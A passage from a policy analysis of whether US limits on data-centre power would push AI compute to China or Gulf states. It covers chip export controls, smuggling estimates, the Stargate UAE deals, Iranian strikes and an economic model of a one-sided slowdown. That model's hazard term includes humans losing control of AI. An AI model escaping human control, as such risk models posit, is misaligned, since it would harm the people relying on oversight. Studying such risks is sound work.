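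Other rules cover the machines and parts that Chinese factories would need to make their own chips. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is now the scarcest part. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data.

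Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

Measured by peak speed, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, because each is far more powerful. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The 1.5 million figure matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also arrived at 4% for 2026, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

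Peak speed probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is more competitive in linking chips together, and it plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips. Data crossing one of these systems has to pass through several layers of the network, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

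The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects it to make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that share to 11%, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

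Estimates for 2030 are less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Legal imports and smuggling

Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips to stay within the American limits. Chinese customers could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and later the H20. They bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States required a licence in April 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that all legal purchases of foreign AI chips came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. It counts the H20s as only 224,000 of these because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. This greatly understates how well the H20 runs inference, which benefits from its fast memory.

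Smugglers appear to have brought in more than this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up allegations in indictments and news reports that companies had diverted chips on their way to legitimate buyers. The total was 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of it from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch got 530,000 after discounting the total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaling it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected.

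Epoch based its second estimate on the black market inside China. It multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by a range of sales per seller, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000. The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

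Direct evidence of individual purchases is much smaller. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made another 904,000 H100-equivalents themselves, more than three quarters of them at Huawei. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports and Epoch's for smuggling brings the estimated total in China to about 2 million at the end of 2025, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had access to.

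### Why American laboratories would stay out of China

An American developer that lost a site in Texas could not use China's spare electricity, because it would need an export licence even for chips it already owned. The exception for H200s is for approved Chinese customers. Licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* That is about a quarter of the compute in Colossus 1. Renting Huawei's chips would not help much either, because all of Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

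Security would rule out a move to China even if the chips were available. The developer would have to keep a copy of its models in a Chinese data centre, and China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations there to support the state's intelligence work. The American government, which restricts chip exports to slow Chinese AI, would probably not let a frontier laboratory take that risk.

Relocation to China would therefore be close to zero under any likely restriction. A halt could help China only through rival gain.

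### How long China would take to catch up

Suppose the United States stopped adding compute at the end of 2026 and China continued at its 2026 rate. The time China would need to draw level follows from these assumptions:

- Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, about two thirds of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend, they add 33 million, for a total of 53 million.
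- The United States has 72% of the total, its share of compute since 2022, or about 38 million.
- China had 2 million at the end of 2025 and adds 1.6 million in 2026. Huawei makes 0.88 million of this, other Chinese companies 0.25 million (the same proportion to Huawei's output as before), and smugglers bring in 0.48 million, as in 2025. No H200s arrive.
- Existing chips do not wear out, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad does not count.

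At the end of 2026 China would then have 3.6 million, and the time to match the American stock is:

(38 − 3.6) ÷ 1.6 ≈ 21.5 years

A constant rate is too pessimistic about China over such a long period. The result changes greatly if Chinese additions grow:

| Chinese additions after 2026 | Years to match 38 million |
|---|---|
| Constant at 1.6 million a year | 21.5 |
| Growing by half each year | 5.2 |
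| Following Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 | 4.7 |
| Doubling each year | 3.5 |

In the third row, Huawei's output stays at 1 million a year through 2028, rises to 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, then levels off, while the other sources stay constant. The 2029 figure is an interpolation. Doubling every year from 2027 looks unlikely, because Epoch expects Huawei's output to be nearly flat until 2028 unless the company gets more foreign memory.

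On all four paths, the United States would still have more compute than China after a two-year halt, but its lead would shrink. If both countries kept adding compute at their 2026 rates, the United States would have about 62 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and China 5.2 million, a ratio of twelve to one. A halt throughout 2027 would reduce the ratio to seven to one.

Most restrictions that governments have adopted are far milder than a halt. Under these assumptions, the United States adds about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 15 times as many as China. A restriction would have to cut American additions by 93% before China, at its current rate, added more.

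National totals do not show how much compute a single developer can use. If the Chinese government pooled most of the country's chips, it could give one developer about as much compute as a leading American developer has, but it would have to take the chips from every other user and connect several incompatible types.

### What would bring China closer sooner

The calculation also assumes that the chips Americans stopped buying would not reach Chinese users. If chip makers kept producing at their 2026 rate, about 24 million H100-equivalents a year would need new buyers. Even a small share of that would be large compared with China's own supply:

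| Share of these chips that reaches Chinese users | Chinese additions per year | Years to match 38 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | 21.5 |
| 5% | 2.8 million | 12.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 million | 8.6 |
| 25% | 7.6 million | 4.5 |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply, so there would be no shortage of buyers. American cloud companies would probably take many of the chips for their sites abroad, and the effect on China would then depend on who rented those sites. The export ban in Section 4 of the Sanders bill would block most of these sales, so a halt without the ban would help China more. Even with the ban, smuggling would become more profitable, and chip makers with unsold stock would press for exceptions.

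Looser export rules would help China even without an American halt. An H200 counts as roughly one H100, since the H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. If the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 were all about as powerful as an H200, they would match Huawei's output for the year. Delivering that many every year would raise China's annual additions to 2.5 million and cut the catch-up time to about 14 years.

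US approval alone does not ensure that American chips reach China. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that H200 shipments had stalled while Beijing promoted domestic chips, and that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

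Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. ChinaTalk's median estimate of all such rentals is about one million H100-equivalents, which would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by half. King puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million, and thinks the lower figure is more likely if news reports are accurate. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out after American frontier laboratories had taken their share.

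ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because the chips are too far away. Carnegie describes deals that suggest otherwise, and training does not need a fast connection to users. The interim rule of 16 November 2026 may cut off much of this supply, although many customers have contracts for five to seven years. If the rule fails to do so, rental would be the easiest way for chips displaced by an American halt to reach Chinese developers. China's surplus of electricity would not matter, because the chips would run on power from Malaysia or Japan.

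Within China, plentiful electricity partly makes up for inefficient chips. The 1.6 million H100-equivalents China adds in 2026 need about 3.4 GW for the computers, at Horinger's 2.1 kW each. Even 15 million a year would need only about 32 GW, or 6% of the generating capacity China added in 2025. The newest chips may need more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch's projection for a Horinger building due to open in early 2028 with Huawei's latest chips implies about 3.6 kW.

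Cheap power does little to offset the cost of the chips, though. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, at $44 billion per gigawatt, would have cost about $36,000. At American electricity prices, free power would save Horinger roughly $1,200 a year per H100-equivalent, so closing the $43,000 gap would take more than 30 years.

American energy limits would therefore matter most if China could get chips in large numbers. As long as export controls hold, China cannot use most of its spare electricity for AI. If Nvidia could sell freely to Chinese customers, they could install as many chips as they could afford, and every gigawatt withheld from American data centres would do more to reduce the American lead. A government that wants to restrict energy at home without helping China has a strong reason to keep its export controls tight.

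China could also solve the chip problem itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030, because by then it might have mastered the most advanced way of printing circuits while American data centres ran short of power. Epoch also thinks China is unlikely to have its own machines for this kind of printing before 2030. A one-year pause like New York's would be over by then, but a halt under the Sanders bill might still be in force.

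## Agreements and incidents in the Gulf and other host countries

American developers could move their data centres to a friendly country that has spare power and permission to import American chips, but not to China. The usual examples are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose governments have plenty of energy and very large investment funds, and want to earn money from something other than oil.

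### What the Gulf has built

The plan for the UAE-US AI Campus, up to 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi, dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In October 2025 only the first 200 MW had a completion date (2026), as Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE*. A year later that part was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

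Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025, aims to have 1.9 GW of computing by 2030, according to Soliman (2026) in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* ("From oil to artificial intelligence") describes an agreement with Nvidia for up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Those first chips would need only about 40 MW if each used as much power as the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that the site was running 100,000 chips of the previous type on just over 200 MW in December 2025.

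| | Announced | Under construction | Running in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW almost finished | None reported |
| Humain | 1.9 GW by 2030 | No figure reported | No figure reported |

The UAE's AI minister said in January that the country's 5 GW campus would cost more than $30 billion, Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives the same sum for the first gigawatt alone. This is more plausible, because at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $220 billion, including computers.

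Soliman estimates that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan a total of 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity. If they built all of it by 2030 and rented it only to American companies that couldn't build at home, it would cover about a quarter of the 35 GW that American AI needs under the lower demand forecast. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because its economies, workforces and electricity systems are small.

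The UAE would also have to build most of the power supply for the campus. The National reports that the country used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, including 3 TWh for data centres. The full campus would use 44 TWh a year, about a quarter of what the whole country used in 2025. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres, and a solar farm with batteries that should deliver another 1 GW day and night from 2027. Even if the campus got all 2 GW, it would need 3 GW more.

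### The chip licences

In late 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the UAE. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for certain buyers. They include the UAE government, G42, its cloud division Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Exporters still need a licence to send top AI chips to anyone else in the country. The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state investment firm, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

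EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that G42's exemption ends in April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 either become American companies or get the department's approval again. Export lawyers and other specialists told the publication they had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake.

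In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters.

Commerce Department staff had advised against loosening the rules. They warned that G42 used Huawei equipment and insecure systems that outsiders might have entered, according to Mail.ru's *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, a Russian summary of a Politico report. Senior officials overruled them. Democrats suspect that money influenced the decision, because a company backed by G42's chairman had bought 49% of a cryptocurrency firm linked to Trump.

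According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the interim rule of November 2026 introduced a licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain parties linked to the United States. The requirement also covers the UAE, with an exception for the approved buyers. American companies that qualify for an exception may therefore still be able to move to these countries without a licence. The requirement does not cover Canada, Finland or India.

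### Why companies went to the Gulf

These projects count as relocation only if companies built in the Gulf because they could not get power in the United States. The best evidence that they did comes from Rod Solaimani, an OpenAI manager, who said that talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 by asking whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand (WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026)). His account suggests concern about future supply rather than the loss of an American site, and OpenAI was getting power in Texas at the time. The first 147 MW at Abilene took 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while Stargate UAE's first 200 MW was still unfinished 17 months after the announcement.

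When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said the project could serve an area within 2,000 miles that is home to up to half the world's population, according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. Serving that area from the Gulf makes technical sense for inference. By Qu and colleagues' formula, a user in Mumbai would get an answer from the Gulf in about 30 ms and from Virginia in about 160 ms, which agrees with Soliman's figures. Companies would want some capacity in the region for this reason even if American power were unlimited.

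Epoch AI suggests that companies also plan data centres in the Gulf to win over Gulf investors. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion. In a leaked memo about seeking Gulf investment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". In November 2026 OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi while funds in the region were reportedly discussing investing in a $20 to $30 billion financing round (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Some of this money pays for American data centres, so the Gulf agreements may have increased construction in the United States.

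Cheap electricity may not be the Gulf's main advantage. Soliman calls Gulf energy the cheapest on the planet, but Amelia Michael, a researcher at GovAI cited by Epoch AI, found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. The heat also makes cooling harder. According to The National, the real advantage is speed, because state companies plan the power plants, the power lines and much of the demand together.

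Diplomacy also mattered. The July rule mentions the UAE's help during the war with Iran, and the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Humain is a Saudi state company pursuing Saudi aims, so its data centres would count as relocation only if American companies rented them to replace sites they had lost at home.

The evidence that an American power shortage led to the agreements is therefore weak. The agreements could still make relocation easier later. If Congress halted construction, G42 would already have land, power plants under way and permission to import chips.

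### What the Iran war hit and what it changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and some hit data centres.

| 2026 | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Iran struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Damage confirmed; cloud services still disrupted in September |
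| 31 March | Iran's Revolutionary Guards called 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets" | Threat |
| 2 April | Iran claimed to have damaged an Oracle data centre in the UAE | The UAE denied it |
| April | An Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a target | Threat; work continued |
| October | A former commander of the Guards warned of attacks on AI sites if the war resumed | Threat |

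Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society reports the warning of 31 March. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports the disputed Oracle claim. Epoch AI counts the Oracle site as attacked, but notes that neither that site nor the AWS sites were AI data centres. None of these sources reports damage to an AI cluster.

The larger effect was on the design of the Emirati campus. In September six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it. Officials want to spread the later phases over several sites, put some buildings underground and add air defences, and they are considering mountain sites for military data. Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, will go ahead with some extra protection. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it. Reuters could not establish whether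 the changes would delay the project or raise its cost, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. But a dispersed campus needs a separate grid connection, backup generators and cooling at every site, and is less suitable for training.

Soliman argues that the Gulf can defend its data centres. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 253 drones and 150 missiles got through. That is an impressive record for defending a country, but a single building is still vulnerable if Iran concentrates its attack there. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of getting through and Iran sends 20 at one site, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

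Investors have mostly stayed. Soliman reports that Brookfield, an asset manager, will go ahead with a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar, while some big American technology companies are waiting to see how the war ends. Epoch AI thought in April that a long war could reduce Gulf funding for AI, which oil exports pay for. It estimated this funding at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI investment that may soon exceed $1 trillion. OpenAI's talks in November suggest that Gulf funding was still available.

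The war also made American sites more attractive than many foreign ones. Epoch AI reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised natural gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, while American prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already at full capacity. Epoch thinks companies might eventually build data centres in the United States that they had planned for Europe and Asia.

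### How fast other countries can build

*The Compute Coalition*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2026, compares ten countries as places to build a 100 MW AI data centre. For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long the site would take to open and how much it would be worth to its owner, counting twelve years of revenue, costs and taxes, plus the site's remaining value at the end of that period.

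Among the ten countries, the UAE was the fastest to take a project from having its main permits and a plan for its power to running its first chips, at 22 months. The United States took 24 months, Britain 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42, and most of the ten took between two and three years. These figures don't count the time a project spends getting its main permits and planning its power, so they leave out much of the time that a moratorium would add.

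For an American site worth about $10 billion, a one-year delay costs $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity for all twelve years costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. A three-month delay costs $178 million, about as much as five years of doubled electricity prices. Epoch's figures also suggest that delays are expensive compared with higher electricity prices.

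Small changes in speed alter the ranking:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | UAE first, 3.5% above the United States, which is second |
| United States nine months faster | United States first |
| United States one year slower | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| India one year faster | India second |
| Short war in the Gulf | UAE 1.7% below the United States |
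| Long war in the Gulf | UAE sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

The short-war scenario adds six months, raises building costs other than computers by 10%, and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. The long-war scenario doubles all three. On a 1 GW site that cost $44 billion, the 1% premium would be $440 million a year, three quarters of the annual electricity bill for Epoch's typical American site.

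The third row is the best support in this model for the relocation argument, and it has since become more relevant. The 24 months are based on a favourable state such as Texas, which stopped new grid connections two months after the paper came out. If the freeze lasts until September 2027, the delay will be slightly longer than the one in the table. But a company can still go to another American state, an option the ranking doesn't include. The model also leaves out chip licences and the risk of theft, and it ranks the return on one data centre without estimating how many each country could host. A 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, so a customer willing to pay slightly more for an American location could cancel out the difference.

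Canada and Finland would be the natural places for data centres displaced from the United States, and both are also among the preferred locations in Qu and colleagues' siting model. Construction in India is cheap but slow. The American company Colt began running a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land, and a typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. In Malaysia, where Johor's data centre industry has already grown quickly, the wait for a grid connection is under three years.

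Much of Europe has longer queues than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain. OpenAI reportedly paused a British project over energy costs, which, if true, shows that a company leaving America can meet the same obstacle abroad. Some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium because of the German backlog. This is a case of scarce power sending projects across a border, but Belgium and Germany are neighbours in a single market, so moving between them is far easier than moving from Texas to Finland.

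### The proposal to steer data centres to democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host the capacity that the United States cannot. They advise governments to shorten the waits for permits and grid connections and not to offer subsidies, because time matters more to companies than price. Developers could get faster approval if they use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades, or accept higher taxes. They also propose that countries approve each other's investments quickly, research AI safety together, and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

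They say they want to shift where AI is built, not speed up AI development overall. In practice the two goals would be hard to separate. If Canada and Finland cut a year from their build times, they would attract projects from the Gulf but also make room for projects that an American restriction had stopped. That is the purpose of the plan for someone whose main worry is authoritarian control of AI, but it also raises the leakage rate, which is a problem for someone who wants a restriction to slow AI.

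The plan also depends on countries that are now slow. Of the democracies in the model, only Finland, Canada and India come close to the United States, and the paper counts no major AI cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Faster approvals could also face local opposition like that which has led to moratoria in American towns.

### Who controls a cluster abroad

A data centre in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law, whoever owns it. American law also covers the American companies involved and, through export rules, the chips. The host government can tax the site, inspect it, require a local partner or insist that certain data stay in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can bargain with a company more easily once the company has invested in a building.

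The host government can also cut the power. The UAE builds quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, and they could use the same authority to hold a project back. A host could go further and seize the site. With as many chips per gigawatt as Colossus 2, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of China's total stock at the end of 2025. But a government that seized them would lose its supply of new chips and probably its American military protection, so seizure is unlikely while relations are good. Quietly threatening the electricity supply is a more realistic way to win concessions.

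Theft is harder to detect. A finished model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Attackers could break in over the network, bribe an employee or gain physical access to the machines. IFP notes that many of the defences have to be part of the data centre, so a developer that rents space from G42 relies partly on G42's security. OpenAI could limit the damage by keeping its newest models in the United States and running only older ones in Abu Dhabi, but then the site would be of little use for frontier work.

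Supporters of the agreements answer that the United States keeps most of the control. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A host that wants better chips or newer models has to stay on good terms with Washington. In February 2026, G42 announced a plan to track its chips with cryptography and verify who uses them. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress the plan could give American officials "total transparency".

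Ownership does not help much at Stargate UAE. The developer is Khazna, a subsidiary of G42, and Reuters reports that G42 is under the control of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The conditions on chips give Washington more influence, with gaps:

| Condition | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved buyers are exempt from licences | Washington can take a company off the list | Officials do not review each shipment |
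| G42's exemption ends in April 2027 | Washington can stop new chips | Chips already installed stay in the UAE |
| G42 can keep the exemption by becoming American | American owners might take control | Nobody outside the government knows what would qualify, and the site would still be in the UAE |
| Data centres that rent a large amount of compute to Chinese companies need a licence | Washington can block large rentals | Officials have to find out who the real customer is |
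| G42 tracks chips and checks users | Officials could see misuse | The scheme is voluntary |

The limit on rentals to Chinese companies is fairly strict. It applies above 12 million points on the scale that export rules use for processing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. But none of these conditions protects a model's weights. The November rule removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, though the Trump administration had never enforced that control.

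American control over the chips also works slowly. Companies replace AI servers every three to six years, so a cluster would stay useful for some time after Washington stopped deliveries, while a host government can cut off the electricity in a day. Canada and Finland could in principle do the same, but companies there could challenge the government in independent courts, and both countries are out of range of Iranian drones. Chinese access to American chips would need monitoring even there. Helberg told Congress that worries about Beijing apply to the "vast majority of US partners", and named Canada as an example.

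## Models of what a one-sided slowdown does to the AI race and to safety

People who want to limit data centres' power for safety reasons hope to give researchers time to learn to control advanced AI and lawmakers time to write rules for it. Critics reply that a country that slows down alone wastes that time, because a less careful rival catches up or the work continues where the country's regulators have no authority.

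### Who makes each argument

Sanders wants a moratorium partly to gain time for AI safety. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (VOA is the American government's foreign broadcaster, and "SI" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.)

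Some people in the industry also want a slower pace. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that slowing AI's capability gains could give safety research and testing an extra year or two. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Neither Amodei's argument nor the letter endorses limits on American electricity or a slowdown by one country alone.

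*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several statements from the other side of the debate. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. These statements were about regulation in general, not energy restrictions specifically. IFP also argued that American authorities have less oversight of models trained abroad.

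### How Gan's model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of this problem in November 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers two countries, a leader and a follower, over a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the top human experts in every field. The model does not cover a restriction that expires before that period begins.

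The leader's progress depends on its compute and on how good its AI already is:

leader's monthly progress = research productivity × √(compute used for capability research)

Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better AI helps build its successors. Compute doubles every six months. The leader puts 50% of its compute into making AI more capable and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At this full speed, it needs 18 months to get from the first milestone to the last.

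The follower starts six months behind and has two ways to advance:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

The second term, which Gan calls diffusion, is everything the follower learns from the leader. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped than you would expect from the size of the lead.

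A simplified version shows why. Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead, and the follower adds 3.4 units a month through its own research and learns 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that pace. But after six months it has closed only 69 units and slowed to about 7.5 a month, so the last 31 units take another six months. The follower also needs 12 months to catch a stopped leader in the full model.

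The last part of the model is the hazard, which is the chance each month of a catastrophic failure or of people losing control of AI:

hazard = (danger of the AI in use + danger of advancing to stronger AI) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The danger from AI already in use accumulates over time, even during a pause. The danger from advancing AI further depends on how far developers go, not how long they take. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research with the usual 5% of compute cuts them by about 64%. If the leader pauses and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, raising safety's share to 55%, a year of safety research cuts them by about 89%.

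Gan says repeatedly that the inputs are illustrative. The six-month lead, the 12 months to catch up and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 81% is calculated from those judgments rather than measured. The leader and follower are generic roles, although the United States and China are the obvious candidates.

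The value of a slowdown depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly hazard without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Without safety research, the final AI's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. This would take about 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the one-year limit on delays.

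### What happens when only the leader slows down

With the follower racing throughout, Gan compares several policies for the leader:

| Leader's policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
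| Cap on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |

The two pauses last equally long, but the one with safety research removes far more risk. During the pause without it, the follower also overtakes the leader. This seriously weakens the argument that any slowdown improves safety, because the benefit comes mostly from what researchers do with the time.

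The last two policies make the leader's own AI safer but raise the total risk. They slow the leader late in the period, when AI is most capable, which gives the follower time to narrow the gap with dangerous AI and less safety knowledge. Under the cap on hazard, the follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A rule that looks good in a study of one country can therefore do harm when a rival is racing.

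The first column assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. Most of the benefit of a pause depends on this assumption, which Gan says is not a finding. Without it, a one-year pause with safety research lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

### An energy limit in the model

None of these policies is an energy limit. They change how the leader uses its compute and let the total keep growing. A limit on power slows the growth of compute and leaves the developer free to go on with capability research. Gan treats compute as a stock that grows at a fixed rate, so the paper has no result for such a limit, but its equations can provide a rough one. The last two rows of this table slow only the leader's compute, keep its usual shares for research and customers, and assume that the first to finish ends the danger:

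| Leader's compute | Months to finish | Risk from the leader alone | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 | 75% | 80% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 | 71% | 80% |
| Does not grow | 32 | 63% | 86% |

Slower compute growth makes the leader somewhat safer, because safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability, but it also lets the follower get closer. If the leader goes at full speed, the follower has covered about 35% of the distance between the two milestones when the leader reaches the second. If the leader's compute does not grow, the follower has covered 71%. The follower never overtakes the leader, but its AI spends longer at a dangerous level. In these calculations, the leader's added safety and the follower's added risk cancel out under a moderate limit, while the added risk is larger under a complete freeze.

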